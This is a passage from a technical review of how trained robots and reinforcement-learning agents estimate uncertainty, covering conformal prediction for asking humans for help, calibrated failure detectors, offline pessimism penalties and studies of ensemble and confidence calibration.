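*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, the first well-known use of conformal prediction to decide when a robot should ask for help. A language model plans the robot's next step. For example, the robot might be told to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one. The model writes four candidate steps, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then assigns a probability to each option, as if answering a multiple-choice question.

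For calibration, people label the correct option in 400 example scenarios. Each scenario's score is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct option. If the threshold is 0.7, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.3. If only one option is left, the robot carries it out, and otherwise it asks a person to choose. If the person always answers correctly, the robot can pick a wrong step only when the correct one is missing from the set, so the limit on how often the correct option is missing is also a limit on how often the plan is wrong.

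In tasks with several steps, each step depends on the ones before it, so the steps are not exchangeable. Ren and colleagues therefore treat the whole task as one case and score it by the lowest probability given to the correct option at any step. If the correct options had probabilities of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.6, the task's score is 0.3, and any cut-off at or below 0.3 keeps all three.

The calibration tasks cover only what happens after correct actions, but a real robot may stray from that path. As long as every set contains the correct option, either the robot or the person picks it, so the robot can first stray only when a set omits the correct option. Calibration limits how often that happens.

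Ren and colleagues tested this on real robots, one sorting toy food over several steps and one doing single-step jobs in an office kitchen. They compared it with a method that built sets from the model's raw probabilities and was tuned to give the same rate of correct plans in simulation.

| Task and method | Target | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
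| Sorting, raw probabilities | none | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Sorting, never asking | none | 41% | 38% | never |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Kitchen, raw probabilities | none | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| Kitchen, never asking | none | 62% | 51% | never |

The plans met their targets, and KnowNo asked less often than the uncalibrated method. In the kitchen, though, the robot completed only 76% of tasks against a target of 85%. The guarantee assumes that the robot can execute whatever step it chooses, that the language model has an accurate description of the scene, and that the person never gives a wrong answer. None of the comparisons included a robot that asks at random, which was a strong baseline in CoinRun.

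A worse model doesn't break the guarantee, but it makes the robot need more help from people. Ren and colleagues also tried GPT-3.5, which tended to favour options D and E regardless of their content. The rate of correct plans stayed at 87%, but the robot now needed help on 86% of tasks.

### Why an overconfident model asks too often

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) drops the assumption that the robot can do whatever it plans. The robot draws ten possible movements from its policy, and a learned model of the world predicts the result of each. One vision-language model describes these results in words, and another estimates the probability that each description is what the user wants, with "none of the above" as the last option. If calibration leaves one movement, the robot performs it. If it leaves several options, the robot asks a question. If it leaves only "none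 of the above", a person takes over the controls, and the robot later trains on the corrections.

After calibration, an overconfident model asks for help too often. Suppose a user says "move the cup to a bin". Both bins are plausible, but the model gives them probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02. Yuan and colleagues require the prediction set to contain every plausible option, so if such cases are common in the calibration data, the cut-off has to fall to 0.02. When the user later clearly asks for the left bin, the model gives it 0.95 and the right bin 0.03. Both pass the cut-off, so the robot asks an unnecessary question. If the model had given each bin 0.5 in the first case, a much higher cut-off would have worked.

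They improve the probabilities before calibration. The model first lists what the user might have meant, with a probability for each meaning, then rates the options under each meaning and averages the ratings. Suppose the instruction is to use the hole on the user's "dominant-hand side" and all ten movement options go to the right. The model now also rates the options for a left-handed user, so "none of the above" gets a substantial share of the probability.

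With 80 calibration scenarios and a target of 85%, this version reached the target in simulation and on two real tasks while asking fewer needless questions than the alternatives. Prompting the model to reason step by step did not work as well, and in some cases led it to ask almost every time. People also intervened less often, on about 6% of steps when the robot moved a cup, compared with 16% for EnsembleDAgger, which relies on disagreement between policies. For inserting a block, the figures were 5% and 26%. Each question counted as a single step, which favours a robot that asks questions, though answering a question is less work than steering an arm. The test sets had only 40 scenarios, so measured coverage could easily be off by 5 points.

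### Calibrated failure detectors

A detector can also monitor a robot as it acts and raise an alarm when failure looks likely. SAFE, from 2025, trains a small network on the internal state of a vision-language-action model to predict at each moment whether the run will fail. It then uses the network's scores on successful runs to set an alarm threshold that varies during a run.

Because the detector is calibrated only on successful runs, the chosen error rate limits false alarms but not the share of failures the detector misses, which matters more for safety. KnowNo's guarantee, by contrast, limits the mistakes themselves.

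SAFE's threshold also becomes unreliable when the robot meets clutter, new objects or reworded instructions. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) deliberately make such changes, run the robot again, and add the results to the training and calibration data. They report F1 scores averaged over nine threshold settings. An F1 score is high only if the detector catches most failures and most of its alarms are right.

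| Robot model | Always predict failure | SAFE | SAFECAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulation | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| π0, real robot | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| π0-FAST, real robot | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

SAFECAST beat SAFE every time. But for π0 on the real robot, both did worse than a rule that predicts failure on every run, which scores well because more than half of those runs failed. The comparison is a little unfair because such a rule is useless as a trigger, but it shows that these detectors are far from dependable. Rajaprakash and colleagues say their method does not restore the formal guarantee under arbitrary changes and may still fail on changes unlike the ones they added.

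### Calibrating the penalty in offline learning

*UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026) applies conformal calibration to pessimism. It builds on implicit Q-learning, which learns from a high expectile of the values of recorded actions. UNIQ lowers the expectile in states where an ensemble of value functions disagrees, so the agent is more cautious there.

To decide what counts as a lot of disagreement, Upadhyay sets aside a fifth of the records and scores each recorded step by

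| r + γV(s′) − V(s) |

which is the gap between the two sides of the Bellman equation. UNIQ takes a high quantile q of these gaps and divides the disagreement in every state by it. Upadhyay describes q as a scale factor for the whole environment "rather than a per-state conformal guarantee".

That is a fair description, and even the average guarantee covers only the gap, which compares two of the network's own estimates, and not the agent's real errors. With a reward of 1 and γ at 0.99, estimates of 10 and 9.09 for successive states leave almost no gap. Estimates of 5 and 4.04 also leave almost none, yet at most one pair can be right. The theorem also limits the gaps on new recorded steps, not the disagreement that UNIQ divides by q. The guarantee therefore falls far short of what the offline theory requires of an uncertainty quantifier, which has to cover the error at every state and action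 at once.

The scaling still helps. Without it, the score on a mixed Hopper dataset fell from 59 to 16. Over nine tasks, UNIQ averaged 85.2, compared with 81.6 for implicit Q-learning and 92.9 for EDAC, which needs far more memory.

UNIQ also subtracts κ times the disagreement from the values in its Bellman targets, and here it uses the raw disagreement, without dividing by q. Upadhyay tried the same κ on several datasets, with one training run for each:

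| κ | Walker, medium | Hopper, medium | Hopper, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.5 | 45.4 | 58.1 |
| 0.5 | 77.4 | 47.7 | 47.5 |
| 1 | 77.4 | 54.9 | 13.7 |
| 2 | 69.8 | 50.1 | 16.7 |

A κ of 1 worked best on one Hopper dataset but failed badly on the other, although both used the same robot. UNIQ therefore uses different values of κ for different tasks, and the designer still has to find them.

### An agent changes its own test cases

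The main objection is that exchangeability fails once an agent acts on its predictions. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car near a pedestrian. Engineers record pedestrians around a slow car and calculate how much room to leave them. The car drives differently with that margin, so pedestrians behave differently, and the recordings no longer represent them. New recordings lead to a new margin, which changes the driving again.

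A threshold for asking has the same effect, since it determines which steps the mentor controls and therefore which states come next. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) states that a conformal threshold is valid only for the policy that produced the calibration data. The problem also occurs outside robotics. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) describes predictions that influence who receives medical care, which changes the health outcomes to be predicted next.

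Choosing among calibrated options also weakens the guarantee. Lyu and colleagues sample several movements from a robot's policy, estimate an upper bound on how far each one departs from what an expert would do, and execute the movement with the lowest bound. Their guarantee covers one movement sampled at random. The selected movement is more likely than the others to have a bound that is too low, which is the optimizer's curse again. Calibration does not affect which movement is selected, because it adds the same correction to every bound.

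The environment can also change independently of the agent. A threshold calibrated on ordinary CoinRun levels carries no guarantee on levels where the coin has moved. The conformal entropy threshold that Karli and colleagues tested on a robot met its target in familiar arrangements but missed it in changed ones. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) excludes from its guarantee the case where an adversary picks queries after seeing the calibration data.

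### What the repairs still assume

Calibrating on whole episodes, as KnowNo does, deals with the dependence between steps. It still assumes that new episodes come from the same source as the old ones and that the policy stays fixed. It also takes a lot of data, because 99 cases now require 99 complete tasks.

If the policy changes, the designer can calibrate again. *C-GRPO* (2026) freezes a policy at intervals during training and rescores its calibration examples, which gives a separate guarantee for each frozen version. This is easy when the examples exist independently of the policy. A robot has to generate new examples by acting, so the new policy must run for a while before it has a valid threshold. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) alternates between acting and recalibrating so that the threshold and everyone's behaviour will ideally converge, which requires each to respond smoothly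 to changes in the other. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that a proof of convergence does not guarantee coverage after each update.

Another fix is to enlarge the threshold in advance. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues bound how much a given change in the car's controls can move the pedestrian. If the calibrated margin is 1.2 metres and the next policy could shift the pedestrian by at most 0.2 metres, the car leaves 1.4 metres. This gives every new policy a guarantee before it runs, but the designer has to know limits on how sharply the car and the pedestrian can react, and needs a first policy that is already safe. The formula also requires at least 150 runs of each policy for 95% confidence that the error rate is at most 10%.

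When the mix of situations changes in a known way, the designer can reweight the old cases. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a medical model calibrated on half infants and half adults, then used where 5% of patients are infants. Each infant case gets a weight of 0.1 and each adult case 1.9. This restores the guarantee if those proportions are right and the same scan still implies the same disease. Reweighting can't help with a kind of patient missing from the old cases. For slow drift of an unknown kind, coverage falls by at most about twice the average total variation distance between the old cases and the new one. A distance of 0.05 could therefore lower coverage from 90% to 80%, but in practice nobody knows the distance.

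Online conformal methods make no assumption about where the cases come from. After every case they adjust the threshold:

threshold ← threshold + η × (miss − α)

Here miss is 1 if the score exceeded the threshold and 0 otherwise, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With α at 10% and η at 1, a miss raises the threshold by 0.9 and a success lowers it by 0.1, so in the long run about one case in ten is a miss. Upadhyay suggests this method for UNIQ, whose guarantee otherwise holds only at the moment of calibration. But the misses can cluster just after the environment changes, when the agent most needs protection, and adjusting the threshold afterwards doesn't help if the first miss was fatal. The method also requires the right answer after each case, including those where the agent did not ask for help.

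*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) offers the repair closest to the formal agents. Its method starts with a policy known to be safe, which could be a mentor's, and a new policy that should perform better. It divides the new policy's probability of taking each action by the safe policy's, so an action that the new policy takes 60% of the time and the safe one takes 10% of the time has a ratio of 6. The method caps this ratio, using the safe policy's record to find the loosest cap that keeps the expected harm below a chosen limit. As the cap rises, the agent's behavior shifts from close to the safe policy's to close to the new policy's.

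This deals directly with the shift that the agent causes, because the agent can compute its own action probabilities even when it has little information about the world. The proof also accounts for the cap being chosen from the data. By contrast, Prinster and colleagues point out that ordinary conformal sets lose their coverage guarantee when they are used to select a policy. In experiments on designing biological molecules, a moderate risk limit even improved the results, because the agent wasted fewer trials on infeasible designs.

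The method assumes that the environment stays the same, and it limits only average harm, so it can still allow a rare disaster. It does rule out any action that the safe policy would never take, because the ratio for such an action is infinite. Like Cohen and Hutter's agent, it leaves it to someone else to try new kinds of action.

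## How well calibrated are the uncertainty estimates of trained agents?

The uncertainty estimates of trained agents often rank errors in roughly the right order, but they are usually far too small, and even the ranking can fail in unfamiliar situations. Most of the exceptions are estimates that researchers trained or adjusted using actual errors or outcomes. The evidence comes from experiments that compare an agent's uncertainty with what happened, many of them in simulators, where a researcher can put the agent in any state and observe the outcome.

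### Does ensemble spread track a model's true error?

Methods such as MOPO subtract a penalty from the reward where a learned model of the environment seems uncertain. In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) tested how well six such penalties follow the model's true error. Their main measure was rank correlation, which is 1 if the penalties and the errors are in the same order, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if the order is reversed. It ignores size, so estimates that are all ten times too small can still score 1.

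In the first test, they trained a model on one set of recordings and measured its errors on recordings of other policies. For the second, harder test, they trained policies inside the model without any penalty, so the policies could exploit its mistakes, and kept the five whose predicted returns were furthest above their real returns. They ran these policies in the model, then loaded each state and action from those runs into the real simulator to see what would have happened next.

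| Penalty | Cheetah, other recordings | Cheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, other recordings | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Largest gap between two networks (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Largest predicted standard deviation (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Variance of the log-likelihood | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |

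The ensemble standard deviation, which here combines disagreement with predicted noise, did best. But on Cheetah it became a much worse guide once the policies were exploiting the model, which is when an offline agent most needs it. This did not happen on Hopper. Ordinary correlations, which depend on the sizes of the values as well as their order, were lower, between 0.49 and 0.67 for the ensemble's standard deviation and variance.

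Lu and colleagues also found that the successful penalties followed the model's error more closely than they followed distance from the data. The penalties were sometimes very low in situations far from any in the data. Since a model can predict well in new situations, this is fine if the designer only wants to avoid bad predictions, but less so if the agent should avoid everything without precedent, as Cohen and Hutter's formal agent does.

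### Right order, wrong size

*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) examined the size of the uncertainty estimates as well as their ranking. Singh tested the publicly released model from *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work*, which predicts the movements of a four-legged robot. Five networks make the predictions, and their disagreement becomes a penalty on the reward. The model receives 32 real steps, then forecasts the following steps from its own predictions and the recorded actions. Singh compared these forecasts with 20 separate stretches of recorded walking.

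Disagreement ranked the errors very well. At 100 steps, the forecast length the method uses in training, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.90. Part of this correlation arises because both quantities tend to grow as the forecast gets longer, but disagreement also ranked the errors better than the number of steps did.

The disagreement was far too small compared with the errors. If the errors were normally distributed with the disagreement as their standard deviation, 68% of them would be within one standard deviation. At 100 steps, only 4.6% were. The disagreement would have had to be 31 times larger to reach 68%.

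One cause is that, in long forecasts, the released code averages the five networks' predictions after each step and starts all five from that average at the next step. Suppose the networks predict that the robot will be between 1.9 and 2.1 metres along, with an average of 2.0. They all start the next step from 2.0 metres, so their disagreement disappears, but any error in the average remains. The spread therefore describes only the latest step, however long the forecast. When Singh let each network continue from its own predictions instead, coverage rose from 4.6% to 33%.

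Another cause is that the five networks share a trunk, the large part that processes the robot's history, and differ only in their small output layers. The networks have 89% of their parameters in common, so anything the trunk fails to capture is missing from all five. To measure the effect, Singh trained new ensembles and tested them on held-out episodes, with each member continuing from its own predictions. Coverage at 100 steps was 42% with a shared trunk and 48% with separate networks, although the separate ensembles had only three members.

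Neither cause explains the whole gap. Even one step ahead, before errors can accumulate, the released model's disagreement covered only 16% of errors and was 6.6 times too small. Separately trained networks also underestimated their one-step errors, though by much less. All the networks probably share some of the remaining error, for example because none can represent the robot's movements exactly.

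The penalty was too small to cover the error of a single step, as well as the errors that built up over 100 steps. The one-step result is the fairest test of the penalty because, as Singh points out, MOPO's theory requires it to cover only single-step error.

No single multiplier would calibrate the disagreement at every forecast length, since the required factor grows from 6.6 at one step to 42 at 368 steps. Singh therefore fitted a separate multiplier for each length, using nine of the ten recorded episodes, and tested it on the tenth. This brought the coverage of one standard deviation to within ten percentage points of 68% at every length. Large errors were still too common, with two standard deviations covering 84% of errors at 100 steps instead of 95%. On Singh's own models, tested on episodes not used to train them, the multipliers worked in only 72 of 180 cases, although average coverage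 at 100 steps was 67%, close to the 68% target.

The released model also estimates how random the robot's movements are, and this estimate was 1,827 times smaller than the one-step error. Singh traced it to a flaw in the training code. The code draws a random sample from the predicted distribution and measures its squared distance from the real outcome. On average, that loss equals

(mean − outcome)² + variance

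so the network can always lower it by predicting less variance, whatever the true randomness. On artificial data with known noise, the flawed loss gave estimates 22 times too small, while the standard loss got the level almost exactly right. The penalty doesn't use this estimate, but anyone who read it as evidence of a predictable environment would have been wrong.

These results cover only one robot with one gait on flat ground. Nobody recorded which data the released model was trained on, so some of the test episodes may have been in its training data. In Singh's own models, testing on training episodes made the disagreement look like a better uncertainty estimate at 100 steps than it was. Singh didn't train a policy, so the study doesn't show how much harm the undersized penalty does, or whether the ranking would stay excellent under a policy that exploits the model.

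### The ranking can disappear with unusual actions

Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, found that the correlation between networks' disagreement and their prediction error can depend heavily on the robot's actions. The experiment used five networks that predict a compressed version of what a camera will see as the Cheetah robot moves. When the actions came from a policy trained for the task, close to the networks' training data, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.68. When the actions were random, it was 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. In a further test that varied the starting situation and the actions separately, the correlation weakened as either became more unusual.

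This is a serious problem for pessimism, because the penalty is supposed to stop an agent from choosing unusual actions. If disagreement is unrelated to the error on those actions, subtracting it will not specifically penalize the dangerous ones.

The failure did not occur with every type of model. Over a mixture of familiar and unusual situations, the correlation was 0.78 for a second type and 0.42 for a third. To correct the failure, Vakalis tried averaging the disagreement with a measure of distance from the training data. This slightly improved the ranking for the type of model used to develop the correction. For the other two, it made the ranking slightly worse, and distance alone did much worse than disagreement. So a designer can't assume that a correction that works for one type of model will work for another, even on the same simulated robot.

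### Risks that exist only in the network

In distributional reinforcement learning, agents learn the whole distribution of possible returns for each action instead of just the average. Designers sometimes use the predicted distributions to make agents choose less risky actions. The distributions are supposed to describe aleatoric uncertainty, whereas disagreement within an ensemble is meant to measure epistemic uncertainty.

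Prasad (2026), in *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?*, audited 33 such agents, trained with three algorithms on small versions of the Atari games Breakout, Seaquest and Asterix. Prasad saved copies of the game while each agent played. To find the true distribution for an action, the program restarted a saved copy, forced the agent to take that action, let it play on as usual and recorded the return. It repeated this 2,000 times for each of the agent's two best actions, in 49 states per agent.

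The audit looked for trade-offs between average return and risk, because a cautious agent might choose differently in those cases. The size of a trade-off is the average gap between two actions' possible returns, paired in order from worst to best, minus the difference between the actions' average returns. For example, if one action gives 4 or 6 and the other gives 0 or 10, with equal probability in each case, both gaps are 4 and the averages are equal, so the trade-off is 4. If the second action gives 6 or 8 instead, both gaps are 2 and the averages also differ by 2, so the trade-off is 0. Even the most cautious agent should then prefer the second action.

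Prasad counted a predicted trade-off as refuted if the restarts ruled out a trade-off that large at 95% confidence. For each agent, the table shows the share of predictions refuted among the 2% of states with the largest predicted trade-offs.

| Algorithm | Breakout | Seaquest | Asterix |
|---|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN | 84% | 84% | 66% |
| C51 | 81% | 95% | 57% |
| IQN | 64% | 79% | 40% |

After correcting for the number of tests, Prasad could not confirm a trade-off in any of the 1,617 states. The agents also seemed to predict risk in arbitrary states. Shuffling the QR-DQN agents' predictions among their states raised the refutation rate only from 79% to 81%. The network predicted a trade-off even in some Breakout states where the ball was already lost and all 2,000 restarts therefore gave the same return.

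An audit that never confirms anything might be broken, so Prasad tested it by building a corridor in which the agent repeatedly chooses between a certain reward of 0.5 and a gamble with the same average reward. The agent could see the size of each gamble. Here the same audit confirmed 143 of 147 trade-offs (97%), and in the other four the gamble had a size of zero. The predicted and true trade-offs had a correlation of 0.92.

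So the algorithm can learn risk when the risk is simple and easy to see. The audit is strong evidence that these agents predict risks that aren't there. It is much weaker evidence that they would overlook real ones, because the games seem to have contained few real trade-offs large enough to detect.

Prasad tried three repairs:

- Training the agent to maximise its worst outcomes instead of its average left 88–98% of the strongest predictions refuted.
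- Averaging the distributions of five networks lowered the refutation rate from 95% to 81% in Breakout and from 95% to 57% in Asterix, but hardly changed it in Seaquest. It also produced the only confirmed trade-offs in these games, eight of them in Breakout. This used the average of the ensemble and did not test its disagreement.
- Rescaling the predictions to fit the true trade-offs worked in the corridor. In the games, it succeeded only by shrinking the strongest predictions to 12–22% of their size, at which point the agent no longer predicted any real trade-off. The predictions contained no useful information to rescale.

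More training didn't help either. In Breakout, the refutation rate stayed above 80% while the agents' scores rose from 8.6 to 14.4.

The effect on decisions varied by game. Prasad compared two ways of picking the safer action, defined as the one with the better average over its worst 10% of outcomes. In Breakout, using the QR-DQN agents' predicted distributions identified the safer action 81% of the time, while choosing the action with the higher average return did so 44% of the time. In Seaquest, the figures were 34% and 63%, so using the predicted distributions to account for risk was worse than ignoring risk. Prasad found no way to tell in advance whether the distributions would help or hurt in a given game.

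Direct measurement is also easy to get wrong. In Prasad's first attempt, copying the game copied its random number generator too, so every restart replayed the same future and all predicted risk looked false. The second attempt used only 200 restarts, and sampling noise made two-thirds of the predictions look true.

### Epistemic uncertainty about values

A pessimistic agent that penalises values needs a measure of how wrong its estimate of the average return might be. The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) calls ensembles the de facto gold standard for measuring uncertainty in ordinary prediction tasks, although their lead over other methods narrows once the individual networks are well calibrated. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) points out that when an ensemble's members differ only in the randomness of training, the ensemble captures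 only the part of the epistemic uncertainty due to that randomness. In its experiments this appeared to be the larger part, which may explain why ensembles work so well.

Ensembles of value networks, which learn by bootstrapping, are less well understood, as *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* (2025) notes.

*Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (Diaz-Bone, Bagatella et al., 2026) studies networks that estimate both a value and the epistemic uncertainty about it. The agent uses this uncertainty to explore, so it seeks out uncertain actions instead of avoiding them, but it needs the same kind of estimate as a pessimistic agent.

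Diaz-Bone and colleagues began with a simple curve-fitting problem in which the data formed separate clusters. An ordinary ensemble of ten networks gave low uncertainty estimates in the gaps between the clusters, where it had no data. A known remedy is to add a different fixed random function to each network. Training makes each network cancel its random function where there are data, and elsewhere the functions should keep the networks' predictions different. But the usual random functions, which are small neural networks, were nearly straight lines, so cancelling them at the clusters also cancelled them in the gaps. Diaz-Bone and colleagues replaced them with wavier functions built from random cosines, and the uncertainty then grew with distance from the data, as it should. The designer has to choose how wavy the functions are, which determines how quickly the uncertainty grows.

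With values, the random functions cause another problem. If g is the random function, the trainable part of the network effectively learns from the reward

r + γ g(s′, a′) − g(s, a)

Suppose the true reward is 1, γ is 0.99, and g is 0.3 at the current step and −0.5 at the next. The network learns as if the reward were about 0.2. The extra terms from g cancel in theory, but in practice they act as noise, which bootstrapping spreads to other states. Diaz-Bone and colleagues therefore trained separate networks for the average value, for cancelling the random function, and for carrying the remaining uncertainty back from later steps.

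They tested this on a task in which a cart has to swing a pole upright, using data from a partly trained policy. They compared the predicted uncertainty with the actual error of the value estimates and checked whether the uncertainty was higher in states that the policy rarely visited. The separate networks did better on both tests, however wavy the random functions were, and their value estimates were also more accurate.

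This is one of the more encouraging results, because Diaz-Bone and colleagues compared epistemic uncertainty about values with true value errors and found a method that improves the match. But the comparison covers one small task and uses correlation, which doesn't show whether the uncertainties were the right size. They offer no guarantee of calibration. Their final exploration algorithm also carries back the absolute size of the uncertainty at each step. This improved exploration, but the result is no longer a spread of plausible values.

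### How confident robots are of success

Vision-language-action models allow a simpler test. A robot either completes its task or fails, so researchers can compare its confidence with how often it succeeds. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025) makes this comparison for four models in LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks. It measures confidence before the robot moves, as the average probability that the model assigns to the parts of its first action.

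They sorted 500 trials by confidence into 12 equal groups and averaged the gap between confidence and success rate across the groups. If confidence is 90% in one group and the robot succeeds in 80% of those trials, that group's gap is 0.10. The average gap ranged from 0.046, for a model called MolmoAct on a set of tasks where it succeeded 94% of the time, to 0.381, for OpenVLA on long tasks where it succeeded 53% of the time.

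A gap of 0.046 indicates good calibration only in a narrow sense. A robot that always reported 94% confidence on those tasks would have a gap of zero, but its reports would be no help in deciding when to ask. The Brier score also rewards telling good attempts from bad ones. It is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure, so a lower score is better. If the true chance of success is 70%, reporting 70% confidence gives an expected score of 0.21, and reporting 90% gives 0.25.

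Zollo and Zemel report Brier scores and success rates for 22 combinations of model and task set. In all 22, predicting the overall success rate for every attempt would have scored better than the robot's own confidence. On MolmoAct's best task set, the constant prediction would have scored 0.060 and the robot's confidence scored 0.062 (lower is better). The comparison is slightly unfair because nobody knows the success rate in advance, but the first action's probabilities still contained little usable information about which attempts would fail.

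OpenVLA's calibration improved until about halfway through the task, then levelled off or got worse. Zollo and Zemel suggest that a robot that has already failed can still be confident about its next movement. Averaging the confidence over 20 rewordings of the instruction cut OpenVLA's average calibration gap on one set of tasks from 0.088 to 0.053. All of these tests were in simulation, mostly on tasks like those the models had trained on.

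*CalVLA* (2026) explains that the problem arises partly because a model that learns by imitating demonstrations never learns whether its own behaviour will succeed. It therefore trains the model's action probabilities on the results of real attempts, so that the probabilities are higher in attempts that succeed.

In *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026) train a second network to predict success from the robot's policy, without changing the policy. They prove that the predictor with the best possible Brier score is the policy's value function, if success gives a reward of 1 and failure gives 0, so they can train the network with a version of the Bellman update. The target at each step is the network's prediction at the next step, except at the last step, where the target is the actual outcome. If the network predicts a 60% chance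 of success now and 40% at the next step, the update pulls the first prediction toward 40%.

The table compares this method with the model's average action probability and with a network trained to predict the final outcome directly at every step. Both networks received only the action probabilities as input and were tested on new tasks. An AUROC of 0.5 is again chance level.

| Robot model and data | Brier, raw probability | Brier, direct training | Brier, Bellman-style training | AUROC, raw probability | AUROC, Bellman-style training |
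|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.364 | 0.206 | 0.197 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| UniVLA, simulation | 0.532 | 0.152 | 0.107 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| π0-FAST, simulation | 0.218 | 0.158 | 0.141 | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| OpenVLA, real robot | 0.282 | 0.344 | 0.192 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| π0-FAST, real robot | 0.294 | 0.243 | 0.228 | 0.48 | 0.57 |

The raw probabilities were no better than chance at identifying failures, but a network that processes them over time can do much better. Taking a simple average lost the useful information, as Karli and colleagues also found for robots that ask for help. Bellman-style training gave the better Brier score in all five cases. The score in the last row is less impressive than it looks, because half of the runs in that dataset failed, so always predicting 50% would score 0.25.

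Bootstrapping spreads errors in offline value learning but improves calibration here, probably because this problem is much easier. The network evaluates one fixed policy from that policy's own attempts, every attempt ends with a known outcome, and training doesn't take a maximum over actions, which would favor overestimates. An offline agent that is improving its policy has none of these advantages.

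### A video model with good calibration

The clearest report of good calibration is for a model that predicts the video a robot will see as it moves. Mei, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *World Models That Know When They Don't Know*, trained an extra network to estimate the probability that the error in each small part of a predicted frame would be below a chosen limit. They trained it on real recordings with losses such as the Brier score, which are lowest on average when the estimated probability is the true one. On test recordings from the same dataset, the estimated probabilities closely matched how often the error was below the limit.

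The ranking was weaker. The correlation between confidence and error was −0.37 and −0.17 in the two main versions of the method. Confidence should fall as error rises, so the negative sign is right, but both correlations are weak. This is nearly the reverse of Singh's result, where the order of the uncertainty estimates was excellent but their size was wrong.

Mei and colleagues also filmed 50 runs with changed lighting, backgrounds, clutter, target objects or grippers, and report that the estimates stayed calibrated even where the video became poor. This is promising, but 50 runs is a small sample, and the method's theory guarantees calibration only for situations like those in the training data.

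### Where the measurements agree

Methods that used real errors or outcomes produced the estimates closest to the right size. Mei and colleagues trained on the errors of predicted video, Francis-Meretzki and colleagues trained on the results of robots' attempts, and Singh's multipliers came from comparing disagreement with recorded errors. Ordinary ensemble training fits each network to the data but doesn't push the spread toward the size of the error, so it isn't surprising that the spread often ranks situations usefully but has an arbitrary scale. However, designers have known errors only for situations that someone has already tried.

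The studies also suggest that good results close to the training data are weak evidence of good performance elsewhere. Disagreement became less useful as an uncertainty estimate when policies exploited the model of Cheetah in Lu and colleagues' experiment, and useless when the actions were random in Vakalis's first experiment.

Other apparent conflicts arise because the researchers measured different things. If a robot must bet on a fair coin and understands the game perfectly, an ensemble would be right to show no disagreement, a distributional agent to predict a wide range of returns, and a success predictor to give a 50% chance of success. Prasad's audit therefore doesn't contradict the good rankings that Lu and colleagues or Singh found for ensembles, and a well-calibrated chance of success doesn't show that a robot can recognize when it lacks experience. Even the rank correlations are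 hard to compare across studies, because Singh's 0.90 covers forecasts of up to 100 steps, where later errors tend to be larger, while Vakalis looked only five steps ahead.

None of these studies compared critic disagreement in SAC-N, EDAC or MSG with the true errors in the critics' value estimates, so they don't show why MSG needed such large margins.

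## Which conditions of the guarantees do trained agents meet?

Trained agents do not reliably meet any of the main conditions behind the guarantees, but some failures matter more than others. An agent with the wrong model of the world can still avoid unprecedented events, but the core of the formal safety proof does not apply if none of the agent's hypotheses predicts disaster.

| Condition | Guarantees that use it | Trained agents |
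|---|---|---|
| The truth is among the agent's hypotheses | Formal Bayesian agents, some offline methods | Fail it in the strict sense |
| Some hypothesis in play predicts disaster after an unprecedented act | Formal agents that respect precedent | Ordinary ensembles almost certainly fail it, though designers can build in a substitute |
| The error bound holds at every state and action | Offline pessimism | Fail it in learned world models, untested for value networks |
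| The representation contains what matters | Offline methods that use features, agents that ask about unfamiliar inputs | Fail it in CoinRun, mostly untested elsewhere |
| A competent mentor answers in time | All agents that ask for help | Meet it some of the time |

### Is the truth among the hypotheses?

Cohen and Hutter can assume that the true environment has positive weight because their agent's class can include every environment that a program could simulate. A network of fixed size can represent far fewer environments, and a real street or hospital is surely not one of them. Training narrows the class further by keeping only one setting of the network's parameters, or five for an ensemble, so even if some setting described the world exactly, training might drop it. Plaut and colleagues note that a short list of possible environments would avoid this problem and make the posterior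 easy to compute, but is unrealistic for most real tasks.

An approximately correct hypothesis may not be enough, because its weight can fall very far, which is unlikely ever to happen to the true hypothesis if it is in the class. Suppose some harmless event happens on half of all steps, and hypothesis A gives it a probability of 40% while hypothesis B gives it 45%. After 1,000 steps, B's weight has typically grown by a factor of about five million relative to A's. If only A also predicts a rare danger correctly, the agent has discarded that warning because of a trivial difference in how well the two hypotheses predict a harmless event.

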